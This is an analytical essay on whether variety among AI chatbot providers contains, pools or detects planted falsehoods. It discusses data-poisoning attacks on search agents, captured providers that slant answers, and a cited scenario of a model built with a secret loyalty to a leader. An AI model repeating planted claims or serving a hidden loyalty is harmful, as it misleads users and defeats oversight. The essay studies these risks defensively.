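# Diversity Across AI Providers and the Resistance of Collective Knowledge to Manipulation

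## What could variety among AI providers protect against?

An AI provider is a company or institution that trains or operates an AI model the public uses. OpenAI runs ChatGPT, Google runs Gemini, Anthropic runs Claude, xAI runs Grok, and the Chinese company DeepSeek runs a chatbot of the same name. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about four in ten use chatbots to search for information. A few companies therefore influence collective knowledge, meaning the factual beliefs a society holds and the sources it uses to form and correct them.

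A monoculture is a population whose members are so alike that one cause can make most of them fail together. If every chatbot worked from the same text in the same way, anyone who got a falsehood into one would get it into all of them. Differences between providers might prevent that, but how much they help depends on which steps in producing an answer differ.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

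A provider starts by collecting an enormous amount of text, most of it from the web. It then removes duplicates, filters out harmful material and evens out the mix of topics and languages. The resulting text is the training data. Providers can differ in what they collect, what they license from publishers and what they throw away. Outsiders seldom know how much they differ, because developers do not usually share full details of their training data (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models as Search Engines*).

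A model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. During pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the network predicts the next word in a stretch of text, and a program adjusts the connections whenever the prediction is off. What the model learns is stored in these connection strengths, called weights, rather than in a list of facts that someone could open and correct. Providers choose the size and layout of their networks, but they have less variety to choose from than the number of model names suggests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most leading models use the same basic design, the transformer, which learns which parts of the input matter most for interpreting the rest.

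After pre-training, a model can continue text but is not yet good at answering questions. In post-training, the provider shows it examples of good answers, then rewards outputs that human raters prefer and penalises outputs they dislike. For mathematics or code, an automatic check can supply the reward. The provider also decides at this stage how readily the model should contradict a user or treat a subject as open to dispute. Two companies could make different choices about this even if their pre-training data were nearly identical.

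When someone types a question, the provider puts a block of hidden instructions in front of it, which Sadeddine and colleagues call the pre-prompt. This is the easiest step to change, because an employee can edit a few sentences and every later conversation will start from the new version.

Many chatbots also use retrieval. The system fetches web pages that match the question and adds their text to the prompt, and the model bases its answer on them. Providers can differ in which search index they use, how they rank pages and which sites they exclude. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) offers some evidence that retrieval can increase the variety of claims models make. The study put 155 topics to 27 models and sorted the responses into 70 million separate claims. It also found that variety had grown substantially over three years, though larger models gave a narrower range of claims than smaller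 ones. More varied claims are not necessarily correct.

### Honest error and manipulation

Any of these steps can go wrong by accident. The training data may be out of date, or the model may fill a gap with something plausible but false. Leading systems still sometimes give false information. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey of the field, cautions against attributing all AI-related misinformation to deliberate attacks.

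Manipulation is a deliberate attempt to make sources convey a claim because it serves someone's interests, whether or not the claim is true. A drug company that floods the web with one flattering trial result is manipulating, even if the result is accurate. An unintended error, such as a chatbot giving the wrong date for a battle, is not manipulation.

A manipulator can look for whatever most providers have in common and target it, which accidental errors don't do. Measurements of how often models make the same mistakes by accident are therefore only indirect evidence of how they would withstand deliberate manipulation. Work on gradual decay calls for similar caution. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed body of training data among varying numbers of models and had the models train on their own output for ten rounds.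 Quality held up better over time when more models shared the data, but the experiment did not test deliberate manipulation.

Manipulators come in two kinds. One is an outsider who plants text where it will enter a model's training data or the pages it retrieves, in order to change its answers. This is called data poisoning, and it doesn't require breaking into anything. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) tested AI search agents on manipulated web content. In one type of attack, the success rate rose from 39% with one planted source to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same source added nothing, so the increase came from the appearance of independent confirmation.

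The other kind of manipulator captures a provider, meaning that its owner, a government or another interested party controls its answers. That party can filter the training data, reward slanted answers in post-training, rewrite the hidden instructions or drop sites from retrieval. *AI in government resilience in an era of AI monoculture*, a forum post, discusses a more extreme scenario in which developers build a model with a secret loyalty to a particular leader.

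An outsider's text can reach every provider that collects it, but the outsider can't control how providers use it. An owner can influence every step, but only at one company, so protecting against the two takes different kinds of variety. Five companies with different owners and one shared search index would be fairly well protected against a slanted owner, but the same planted page could mislead all five.

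### One false claim, five providers

Suppose a food company wants to spread the false claim that regulators have found a rival's sweetener damages the kidneys. The company sets up a few dozen websites to publish the claim, and people start asking five chatbots, A to E, whether the sweetener is safe.

Chatbot A searches the web, finds the sites and repeats the claim. B does the same, because its provider buys search results from the same index. C uses a different index, which doesn't include the sites. D finds the sites, but its provider trained it to look for a regulator's own notice before reporting a ruling, and there is no notice. E answers from training data collected before the sites existed.

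At this point the falsehood has reached the users of A and B. Containment means limiting a falsehood to the users of the providers that repeat it, and it requires no action from anyone. People who use C, D or E avoid the claim without learning that they did.

Variety among providers can contain a falsehood without reducing the average share of users who receive it. Suppose each of five providers has a 40% chance of repeating a planted claim, independently of the others, and their audiences are equal in size and do not overlap. On average, 40% of users receive the falsehood, the same share as if all five companies ran a single model with a 40% chance of repeating it. With the single model, the claim reaches everyone 40% of the time. With five independent models, it reaches everyone about 1% of the time (0.4⁵), but it reaches at least one provider's audience about 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵).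 Whether variety is better overall depends on whether a falsehood does disproportionate harm when everyone receives it. It plausibly does, since otherwise people who got the right answer can correct the others.

Providers' real audiences also differ greatly in size. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* reports that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Microsoft's Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok and 6% Claude, with some people using several. A falsehood that only ChatGPT repeated could therefore reach about seven times as many people as one that only Claude repeated. Many people also see AI answers without choosing a chatbot. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes, so the company behind a popular search engine has an audience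 well beyond its chatbot's users.

If someone asks all five chatbots the sweetener question and takes the majority answer, they get the truth, even if they normally use A, because three of the five do not repeat the claim. Combining several sources' answers to get a more accurate one, for example by majority vote, is called pooling. Pooling needs a person or a piece of software to ask the questions, and it only works if most of the providers are right on the question at hand. If one more chatbot repeated the claim, pooling would do harm, because everyone who relied on the vote would get the wrong answer, including regular users of the two chatbots that were right.

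Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, give pooling qualified support. They examine the standard objections to a whole field relying on one algorithm, mostly in hiring, and reject several. One objection they find more compelling is that a monoculture forgoes the "wisdom of crowds", provided the single algorithm is only about as good as each of the varied ones. (If one chatbot were far more accurate than the other four, asking it alone could beat the vote.) They also observe that one system could combine several different algorithms and do at least as well, though they are unsure this is practical. On that view, pooling needs different models but not necessarily different companies, although a single owner of the combined system would control the whole panel.

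Detection means noticing a likely falsehood because sources disagree. It also depends on someone comparing answers, but it can survive a wrong majority. If E alone held out, a vote would go four to one for the falsehood, and the split would still give a careful person a reason to look for the regulator's notice. With equal audiences, and each person using one chatbot, the three benefits come apart like this:

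| Providers that repeat the claim | Users who get the falsehood | Majority answer | Visible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 40% | right | yes |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | wrong | yes |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | wrong | yes |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | wrong | no |

When all five chatbots repeat the claim, checking makes matters worse, because someone who asks all five comes away more confident in it than someone who asks only one.

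When chatbots disagree, somebody has to follow it up, because disagreement does not show which answer is false and can also result from honest mistakes or open questions. It is doubtful that many people would. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that across 27 countries and territories, 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source. That is fewer than half of the users, and asking a second chatbot is presumably more work than clicking a link. Users do notice some errors. Haner's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes. But that figure leaves out errors people did not recognise, which are the kind a competent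 manipulator aims for.

Still, not everyone has to compare chatbots, because one journalist who does so and publishes the result can warn everyone else. But Hedden and Raghavan, again writing about hiring, suggest that bias may be easier to find when every outcome traces back to a single algorithm. Likewise, auditing one chatbot would be simpler than auditing five.

### Five names may not be five sources

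The sweetener example assumed that C, D and E really differ from A. The central difficulty with relying on variety is that products from different companies may make the same errors. Sadeddine and colleagues describe "downstream providers", which buy access to another company's model and offer it to their own customers. A customer who consults two such products may mistake one model's answers for two opinions. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* similarly warns organisations using AI systems to check one another that putting the same query to closely related models does not provide the independent verification it appears to.

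Whether Apple's assistant, Siri AI, and Google's Gemini count as one source or two depends on how a falsehood gets in. The two companies jointly announced in January that Apple would base its next generation of models on Gemini (Google, 2026). But Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, told journalists in June that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its own customers and does not rely on Google Search as its knowledge base, 9to5Mac reported. A falsehood that entered Gemini through its training might therefore also appear in Siri, while a newly planted web page would have to get into Apple's separate retrieval system.

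Even companies that build their models separately draw on much the same web, and some train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compares the brands that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models recommend to shoppers. Anthropic's flagship models drew 43–52% of their picks purely from what they had learned in training, against 8–29% for OpenAI's. The two companies' models recommended different brands but tended to leave out the same ones. A shopper who compared them could easily mistake their disagreement for independence and not find out what both had missed.

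Variety is still possible, because many models can be equally accurate at the same task yet disagree about individual cases. But according to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), standard training often fails to produce this variety unless developers deliberately aim for it.

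## How much does another source help if it makes the same mistakes?

Asking two products that run the same model amounts to asking once. Most pairs of chatbots are less alike, but they may still fail on some of the same questions. We can use probability theory to calculate how much a second, fifth or ninth source then adds, and the amount differs for pooling, containment and detection.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

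The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785. Jurors vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. Condorcet assumed that every juror has the same probability p of being right, that p is above one half, and that the jurors err independently, so that one juror's mistake on a case says nothing about whether the others are mistaken too. Under those assumptions a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority, and the probability approaches certainty as the jury grows. (The jury needs an odd number of members, to avoid ties.)

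Suppose two jurors join a jury that has already voted. They can change the verdict only if the margin was a single vote. If the right side was one vote short, two correct newcomers make the verdict right, and if it was one vote ahead, two mistaken newcomers make it wrong. When each juror is right with probability p, the newcomers are p/(1 − p) times as likely to correct the verdict as to spoil it. For jurors who are right 70% of the time, that ratio is 2.3, so each added pair makes the jury more accurate on balance.

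If the jurors are AI sources, each independently right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right with probability 0.837. This is the sum of the probabilities that exactly three, four or five are right (0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168). With nine sources, the probability rises to 0.901.

If independent sources are each right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. Nine sources that are each right 30% of the time produce a right majority only 10% of the time. Sources that are accurate in general can still be right less than half the time on a particular question, and a manipulator only needs to lower their accuracy that far on the question being targeted.

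The assumptions that all sources are equally accurate and that a question has only two possible answers also matter for chatbots. If one source is right 90% of the time and four others 70%, the majority of the five is right 89% of the time, so asking the best source alone is slightly better than voting. A chatbot asked for a date can give many different wrong answers, and honest errors may be spread among them. If two of five sources give the right year and the other three give three different wrong ones, the right year still gets the most votes. Sources that repeat a planted falsehood all give the same wrong answer. The two-answer model therefore tends to overestimate how often accidental errors win the vote, but it is about right for manipulation.

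Independence is the assumption that most clearly fails. *Jury theorems*, a survey of such results, concludes that the near-infallibility of large groups is "incorrect in almost all real applications".

### One common cause

A small change to the model adds shared mistakes. With probability c, all the sources give the same answer, as if one had answered and the rest had copied it. That answer is right with probability p. With probability 1 − c, the sources answer independently, as Condorcet assumed.

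The number c is also the correlation between any two sources, which is 0 when they err independently and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. Two sources are both right with probability cp + (1 − c)p², which exceeds the p² for independent sources by c × p(1 − p). If the two always matched, the excess would be p(1 − p). The correlation is the first excess divided by the second, which equals c.

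With sources that are right 70% of the time, the majority does as follows:

| Number of sources | Independent | Common cause, c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.782 |
| 9 | 0.901 | 0.821 |
| 25 | 0.983 | 0.870 |
| Infinitely many | 1 | 0.88 |

The ceiling of 0.88 is the sum of two cases. In the 60% of cases where the sources answer independently, a panel of unlimited size is always right, which contributes 0.6. In the other 40%, the panel is right only as often as a single source, which contributes 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Adding sources can't remove the remaining 12% of errors, because on those questions all the sources make the same mistake.

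The common cause lowers the accuracy of a nine-source vote by eight percentage points. It has a far larger effect on the all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every source gets wrong, which rises from about 1 in 50,000 (0.3⁹) for independent sources to 12%. On those questions both containment and detection fail. A moderate correlation can therefore leave pooling fairly useful while removing most of the protection that variety seemed to offer against errors that every source makes.

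### How many votes is a panel worth?

A common way to express the loss is the effective number of independent votes, meaning how many fully independent sources would carry as much information as a given correlated panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish. For k sources with correlation ρ between each pair, the effective number is

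k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The formula follows from the variance of the panel's average score. Each source scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and σ² is the variance of one score, a measure of its spread around its average. The share of sources that are right on a question is the mean of k such scores. If the scores are independent, this mean has variance σ²/k, which shrinks as the panel grows. If each pair of scores has correlation ρ, the variance becomes (σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ), because each score also varies with the k − 1 others. A panel of m independent sources would have variance σ²/m, and setting the two equal gives m = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

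At a correlation of 0.4, five sources are worth 1.9 votes and nine are worth 2.1. As k grows, the formula approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 2.5 here. The limit is ten votes at a correlation of 0.1 and 1.25 at 0.8. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, writes the same variance as σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k), which separates the part that averaging can remove from the part it can't. Similarly, owning shares in more companies reduces the risk specific to each company but not the risk that the whole market falls.

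Under this formula, making sources less alike can help more than adding more of them. Five sources whose correlation drops from 0.4 to 0.2 are worth 2.8 votes, more than an unlimited number of sources at 0.4. How much this matters in practice depends on how correlated real models are. In Kohli's measurements, a panel of nine AI judges was worth only about two votes.

The formula assumes that every pair is about equally correlated. Suppose two of three products are the same model under different names and the third is independent. The average correlation is one third, and the formula gives 1.8 votes, although there are two sources. The result is too low because a plain average counts the duplicated model twice.

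A bigger limitation is that the effective number measures how much the share of right answers varies, not how often the majority is right. In the common-cause table, the majority of nine sources is right with probability 0.821, but two independent votes, with ties broken by a coin toss, would score only 0.70. Two panels with the same correlation can also differ greatly in how often their majorities are right. Suppose no source copies another, but 70% of questions are easy and 30% are hard. Each source is right with probability 0.89 on easy questions and 0.26 on hard ones, and the sources err independently within each kind. Each source is again right 70% of the time overall, and the correlation between any two is still 0.4.

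For a vote, this panel is much worse than the one with copying. Nine sources reach only about 0.72 and infinitely many reach only 0.70, because a large panel is almost always right on the easy questions and almost always wrong on the hard ones. The panel is better for detection, since one or two sources usually get even a hard question right. All nine are wrong only 2% of the time, compared with 12% with copying. The two panels can't be told apart from accuracy and correlation alone.

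### What pairwise correlation leaves out

An example with three models shows what is missing. Suppose models A and B are each wrong half the time, independently of each other, so the four combinations of right and wrong are equally likely. Model C can follow either of two rules. Under the first, C is wrong whenever exactly one of A and B is wrong. Under the second, C is wrong whenever A and B are both right or both wrong.

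| A | B | C, if wrong when A and B differ | C, if wrong when A and B match |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | wrong |
| right | wrong | wrong | right |
| wrong | right | wrong | right |
| wrong | wrong | right | wrong |

Under either rule, the columns for any two models show each of the four possible combinations exactly once, as they would for two fair coins. Every model is wrong half the time and every pairwise correlation is zero, so an auditor who compared the models two at a time would get identical results under both rules. But the three models are never all wrong if C is wrong when A and B differ, while they are all wrong 25% of the time (the last row) if C is wrong when A and B match. Three fully independent models would all be wrong 12.5% of the time.

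Error rates and pairwise correlations are not enough to calculate how often three or more models are all wrong at once. Chen proves this in general and describes the underlying mathematics as classical. With only two models, their error rates and correlation determine how often both are wrong.

The trio that is never all wrong has a right majority only in the first row, 25% of the time. The trio that is sometimes all wrong has a right majority in the other three rows, 75% of the time, so it is better for pooling. The first trio is ideal for detection, because one model dissents whenever its majority is wrong, while the second trio is unanimous whenever its majority is wrong. Which trio is better depends on the purpose, so a description of a set of models as "diverse" is incomplete unless it says what the diversity is for.

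The all-wrong rate also limits every method that picks one of the models' answers. If all the models are wrong on 5% of questions, then no vote, and no program that sends each question to the model most likely to be right, can be correct more than 95% of the time. Chen shows that estimates of this rate based on pairs of models get worse as the panel grows. A standard method assumes that the models share a single factor that follows a bell curve, which might represent how hard the question is. Under that assumption, the predicted all-wrong rate shrinks towards zero as models are added. But if some questions make every model fail, the true rate levels off at the share of such questions. The prediction is exact for two models but can be too low by any factor for a large enough panel. In Chen's tests, the all-wrong rate was higher than predicted on open-ended mathematics, with 67 models, and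 on programming problems, with 18. The rate can instead be measured directly by giving all the models the same questions and counting how often they all fail.

### Jurors who share the same evidence

The common-cause model doesn't explain where shared mistakes come from. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, trace them to the evidence jurors share. In Condorcet's model, each juror in effect receives a separate clue about the truth, but jurors in a courtroom see the same witnesses and exhibits. The facts of the case affect their votes only through this shared evidence.

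In a 2002 working paper, Dietrich and List describe a case in which the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. The jurors can't think of an innocent explanation for the hair, and adding more jurors wouldn't supply one.

The model redefines a juror's competence as the chance of matching the ideal interpretation of the evidence, which is the verdict a perfect reader of it would give. This chance is always better than even, perhaps 95% if the evidence is overwhelming and 55% if it is thin. Given the evidence, the jurors' mistakes in reading it are independent. One might take a defendant's smile as a sign of innocence and another as a sign of guilt. The model also allows some jurors to miss the smile altogether, as long as nobody has information from outside the common pool.

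Dietrich and List prove that as such a jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal interpretation of the evidence. The probability that the majority is correct therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. In most earlier models of dependent jurors, the probability of a correct majority still approached certainty, as Condorcet had concluded, but more slowly, provided the dependence was not too strong. Shared evidence lowers the limit that this probability approaches.

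Suppose the evidence points the right way in 90% of cases and each juror reads it correctly 80% of the time. One juror is right 74% of the time, including the cases where the juror happens to be right by misreading misleading evidence. A majority of nine jurors is right 88.4% of the time, and no jury can exceed 90%. In the 10% of cases where the evidence misleads, adding jurors makes the verdict less accurate, because a larger jury is more likely to reach the conclusion the evidence points to. A single juror is wrong in 80% of those cases, and a majority of nine is wrong in 98%.

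The 2004 paper also concludes that even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt, depending on how strict the standard of reasonable doubt is. If the court requires 95% certainty and the evidence can support only 90%, even a thousand guilty votes can't justify a conviction. The same limit applies to asking many chatbots whose answers all rest on the same few web pages.

Planted evidence fits this model closely, since the food company in the sweetener example changes the evidence that the chatbots read. But in the courtroom, misleading evidence arises by chance, and the model treats its frequency as fixed. A manipulator chooses the question and then works to make the evidence on it misleading, so an average over ordinary questions is a poor measure of the risk.

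Some planted pages would not fool an ideal reader, who would notice that no regulator had issued the supposed ruling. Such evidence is not misleading in Dietrich and List's sense, so their theorem would predict that the majority is right. But that prediction assumes every juror has a better than even chance of reading the evidence properly, whatever the evidence is, and text written to exploit the habits of AI models may break that assumption. A manipulator can therefore win with evidence good enough to fool an ideal reader or, with less effort, with evidence that fools most of the actual readers, and better reading helps only against the second method.

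Another body of evidence, however, raises the limit on accuracy. If three bodies of evidence each point the right way 90% of the time, independently of the others, and a large panel reads each one, a majority of the three panels is right 97% of the time. No number of readers could reach that with one body of evidence. A tenth chatbot that searches the same index as the others is only another reader. A chatbot with its own index, or one that learned about the subject before the planted pages existed, may bring other evidence.

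### When someone controls a vote

All the sources so far have been honest, even when mistaken. An owner or government that has captured a provider can make it answer a chosen question falsely every time. The table below shows how often the majority of five sources is right when some are captured and the honest ones err independently. It also shows how often one of the five picked at random is right.

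| Captured sources | Majority, honest sources right 70% | Random pick, 70% | Majority, honest sources right 90% | Random pick, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0.837 | 0.70 | 0.991 | 0.90 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.652 | 0.56 | 0.948 | 0.72 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.343 | 0.42 | 0.729 | 0.54 |
| 3 of 5 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.36 |

With one captured source, the majority is right only if at least three of the four honest sources are right. If each honest source is 70% accurate, this happens 65.2% of the time. Voting is still better than picking a source at random, which is right 56% of the time, but it is now worse than asking one source known to be honest. At 90% accuracy, the majority is right 94.8% of the time, so voting is more accurate than even a known honest source and largely cancels the effect of the captured one.

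When two of the five sources are captured, the majority is right only if all three honest sources are right. The probability of this is 0.729 if each honest source is 90% accurate, but only 0.343 if each is 70% accurate. At 70%, a person would do better to pick one chatbot at random and believe it. If three sources are captured, they decide every vote.

In a large panel, the majority tends towards the truth as long as the captured share stays below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the probability that an honest source is right. That threshold is 29% of the panel when p is 0.7 and 44% when p is 0.9. Making honest sources more accurate therefore also makes the panel harder to capture, because every honest mistake is a vote that the manipulator doesn't have to obtain. A provider's record won't necessarily reveal that it is captured, because its owner can let it answer well on every question except the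 ones they want to manipulate. A scheme that gives more weight to sources with good records would then give the captured one more weight too.

Whether people gain from pooling depends on which product they would otherwise have used. When honest sources are 70% accurate and one source is captured, a vote raises the captured provider's users from no chance of a right answer to 65.2%, but lowers everyone else from 70% to 65.2%. When honest sources are 90% accurate, both groups gain. The case for pooling against manipulation is therefore good when honest sources are accurate on the question and few votes are compromised, but poor on obscure or fast-moving questions, where honest sources are least accurate and manipulation may be easiest.

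An outsider can do the same damage without controlling any of the companies. If two of five chatbots use the same search index and both repeat a page planted there, the effect on the vote is the same as if two owners had slanted their products. When each chatbot is otherwise 90% accurate, one successful plant lowers the majority's accuracy from 0.991 to 0.729. The vote's resistance to manipulation therefore depends on how many sources a single act can turn, which can't be determined from the number of companies.

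Detection holds up better than voting in these examples. With one captured source and 90% accuracy elsewhere, at least one honest source contradicts the captured one 99.99% of the time. But five honest sources of that accuracy also disagree on 41% of two-answer questions. At 70% accuracy, they disagree on 83% of them, compared with 99% when one of the five is captured, so disagreement is almost no evidence of manipulation. Disagreement is a useful warning only when honest sources usually agree.

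### Can diversity beat ability?

In all these calculations, accuracy matters at least as much as variety. Hong and Page (2004) make a well-known argument that seems to contradict this. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, they claim that "diversity trumps ability" under certain conditions, meaning that a team picked at random from a pool of capable problem solvers does better than a team of the best individuals.

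Their main evidence is a computer simulation of a search for high ground. Two thousand points lie on a circle, each with a random height between 0 and 100. A problem solver is a list of three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11. It uses each step size to check a point that many places ahead, moves there if the point is higher, and stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher point. Team members take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck, until none of them can find a higher point.

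A team of the ten best solvers reached an average height of 92.56, while a team of ten random solvers reached 94.53. Hong and Page explain that the best solvers tend to be similar, so they get stuck in the same places. When solvers could take steps of up to 20 places rather than 12, the random team's lead grew from about 2.0 points to 2.6. With teams of twenty, the lead shrank to 0.9 because the larger team of top performers was more varied.

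They also offer a theorem that a large enough team of solvers drawn at random will beat an equally large team of the best solvers. The theorem assumes that no solver always finds the highest point, that wherever one solver gets stuck another can make progress, and that there is a single best solver.

A decade later the mathematician Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, attacked both parts. The theorem was false as stated, because it needed the further assumption that no two points have the same height. With that repaired, she argues, it is trivial. It compares a team containing every kind of solver, which by assumption always succeeds, with a team of identical copies of the best one, which by assumption sometimes fails. The copies come from the way the theorem draws its teams. With six kinds of solver, throw a die fifty times and the resulting team will almost certainly include all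 six. Throw it 10,000 times, keep the best fifty, and the team will almost certainly be fifty copies of the same solver. Nobody hires staff this way. (Hong and Page had noted that the exact copies were an artefact of the simplified version they printed, and that in the general version the best solvers are merely similar.)

Thompson reproduced the result of Hong and Page's simulation but attributes it to randomness, which often improves algorithms. The teams she built to have the highest possible diversity score on Hong and Page's measure did worse than the typical random team.

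That last objection has not held up well. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, ran the simulation on 1,000 random landscapes, and the random team won 97.6% of the time. They then built teams without any randomness to cover as many different step sizes as possible, and these clearly beat the random teams. The problem was the diversity measure, which counts a solver with steps 5, 6 and 9 as completely different from one with steps 9, 5 and 6, although both can reach the same places. A team can therefore score high and still have few distinct ways of getting unstuck. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* likewise defends diversity as the explanation and calls for researchers to define and measure it more carefully. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* rejects Thompson's mathematical criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant,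 but finds value in her discussion of randomisation.

But Grim and colleagues also found that the result depends on the landscape. On Hong and Page's random heights, doing well on one problem doesn't predict doing well on the next, so the "best" solvers are just the luckiest. Grim and colleagues made neighbouring points similar in height, so some solvers had skill that carried over between problems. Once the landscape was smooth enough, the team of top performers won, though by a small margin. With a wider choice of step sizes, the random team could win again. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

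A more basic obstacle with factual questions is that the person asking may be unable to test the answers. In Hong and Page's model, every solver can see the true height of each point it checks, so the team keeps a better answer as soon as any member finds it, without a vote, and a member with nothing to add does no damage. Some AI tasks are like this, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. But a person who asks five chatbots whether a sweetener damages the kidneys has no such test. One chatbot may have found the right answer, but the person still has to work out which one.

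## What do crops, software and banks show about uniform systems?

Farmers, programmers and bankers have all relied on systems that looked varied but failed together. The calculations assume a shared weakness. These cases also show how one arises and how people recover from it.

### The corn blight of 1970

Hybrid corn seed comes from crossing two parent lines, and the line that bears the seed must not pollinate itself. Seed companies used to pay crews to pull off its tassels, the male flowers. In the 1960s many switched to a trait called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which keeps a plant from producing working pollen. The trait sits in the cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus. Plants inherit it only from the mother, so every hybrid with a Texas-type mother had it, whatever its other genes were. Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem* estimates that 85 to 90% of the corn grown in the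 United States in 1970 had the trait.

Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, had been a minor problem in the country until then. A new strain of the fungus, race T, put most of the country's corn at risk because it produced a toxin that made it extremely damaging to Texas-type corn. Haridas, González and colleagues found in *T-Toxin Virulence Genes* (2023) that race T samples from widely separated places carry the toxin genes in the same arrangement, which suggests that the strain arose only once.

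Race T spread through the southeastern states between late February and June. Winds then carried its spores north, and by late August it had reached Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario. In July, forecasters expected an average of 83.1 bushels an acre, but by December the estimate had fallen to 71.7. Bauer puts the loss at about 15%, part of it due to drought, and some fields lost nearly everything. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* puts it at 16%, or about $8 billion in today's money, and attributes the epidemic to bad luck rather than a blunder by breeders.

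Art Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, had described the danger that spring, as Shike recounts in *When the Corn Died*. Hooker pointed out that the hybrids varied genetically because breeders used many different lines, but that their cytoplasm was "essentially uniform". Chatbots that differ in most respects but share a search index are in the same position.

The few plants without the trait made the cause easy to see. A researcher at the seed company Pioneer gave his father enough seed to plant 15 acres in Indiana with a new hybrid that lacked the trait. The field looked so much healthier than those around it that farmers drove over to find out what he had done differently. Researchers in Wisconsin had already made such a comparison deliberately, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025). They planted lines identical except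 for the trait, and only the Texas-type plants were susceptible to another leaf disease. Detecting the cause this way would have been impossible if all corn had carried the trait.

Once people knew the cause, uniformity made the remedy simple. The industry could stop using the trait and go back to pulling tassels. It had enough resistant and partly resistant seed for about half the 1971 crop, and the hardest-hit areas got a larger share. But Bauer credits that year's record yields mostly to the weather. A warm, dry spring let farmers plant early, and a cool, dry midsummer held the fungus back. By the 1972 planting season, race T was no longer a problem.

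A search provider can remove a planted page much faster than a seed company can grow new seed, although a falsehood is harder to remove from a model's weights. But someone has to notice the falsehood first, which is harder than spotting blighted corn because people who believe a false claim show no visible sign of it.

### Why mixtures slow some diseases

If uniformity makes a crop vulnerable, mixing varieties should protect it. *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Zhu et al., 2000) tested this on an unusually large scale in Yunnan, China. Farmers planted mixtures in all the rice fields of five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999, with single-variety plots for comparison. The region's glutinous rice is very susceptible to rice blast, a fungal disease. Farmers planted one row of it for every four or six rows of a more resistant hybrid (Borromeo, Leung and Mew).

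Glutinous rice grown in the mixtures had 94% less severe blast and yielded 89% more than in the single-variety plots. By the end of the second year, the farmers had stopped spraying fungicide. However, some of the combinations Zhu's team identified did not control blast, according to a summary of the trial by ECHO, an organisation that supports small farmers.

Mixing works by making a fungus waste its spores. Suppose that in a field of identical plants, each diseased plant infects four others. In an even mixture of five varieties, a fungus that can attack only one of them lands on a suitable plant a fifth of the time. Each diseased plant then infects 0.8 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. A fungus that can attack all five varieties still infects four plants from each diseased one, so the mixture does nothing to slow it. (This assumes that spores land at random, whereas many fall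 close to where they started.)

Evidence from animals and bacteria fits this reasoning. Paplauskas (2026), in *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model*, reanalysed 211 comparisons from 48 studies and found that genetic diversity among hosts clearly reduced the success of parasites that infect a single species. For parasites that infect several species, the estimated effect was smaller and could have been due to chance. The test is indirect, because a parasite confined to one species might still infect every genetic type within it.

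Text that manipulates chatbots by exploiting one company's way of ranking pages resembles the specialised fungus, and switching to a different ranking method would stop it. A forged study that would convince any careful reader is more like the fungus that attacks every variety, and adding providers would do little against it. Unlike a fungus, whose spores land where the wind takes them, a manipulator can also write a separate page for each provider.

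The rice trial also differs from the chatbot case in how the harm spreads. Blast passes from plant to plant, so resistant rows protect the susceptible rows between them. A planted page reaches each chatbot directly. If chatbot A is susceptible to a falsehood, chatbot C's resistance protects A's users only if A would otherwise have picked up the falsehood from something C produced. Part of the benefit in Yunnan may also have come from differences in plant height. *Panicle blast and canopy moisture in rice cultivar mixtures* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2005) reports that the glutinous varieties were 35 to 40 centimetres taller than the hybrid, and taller plants among shorter ones may stay drier, which discourages the fungus.

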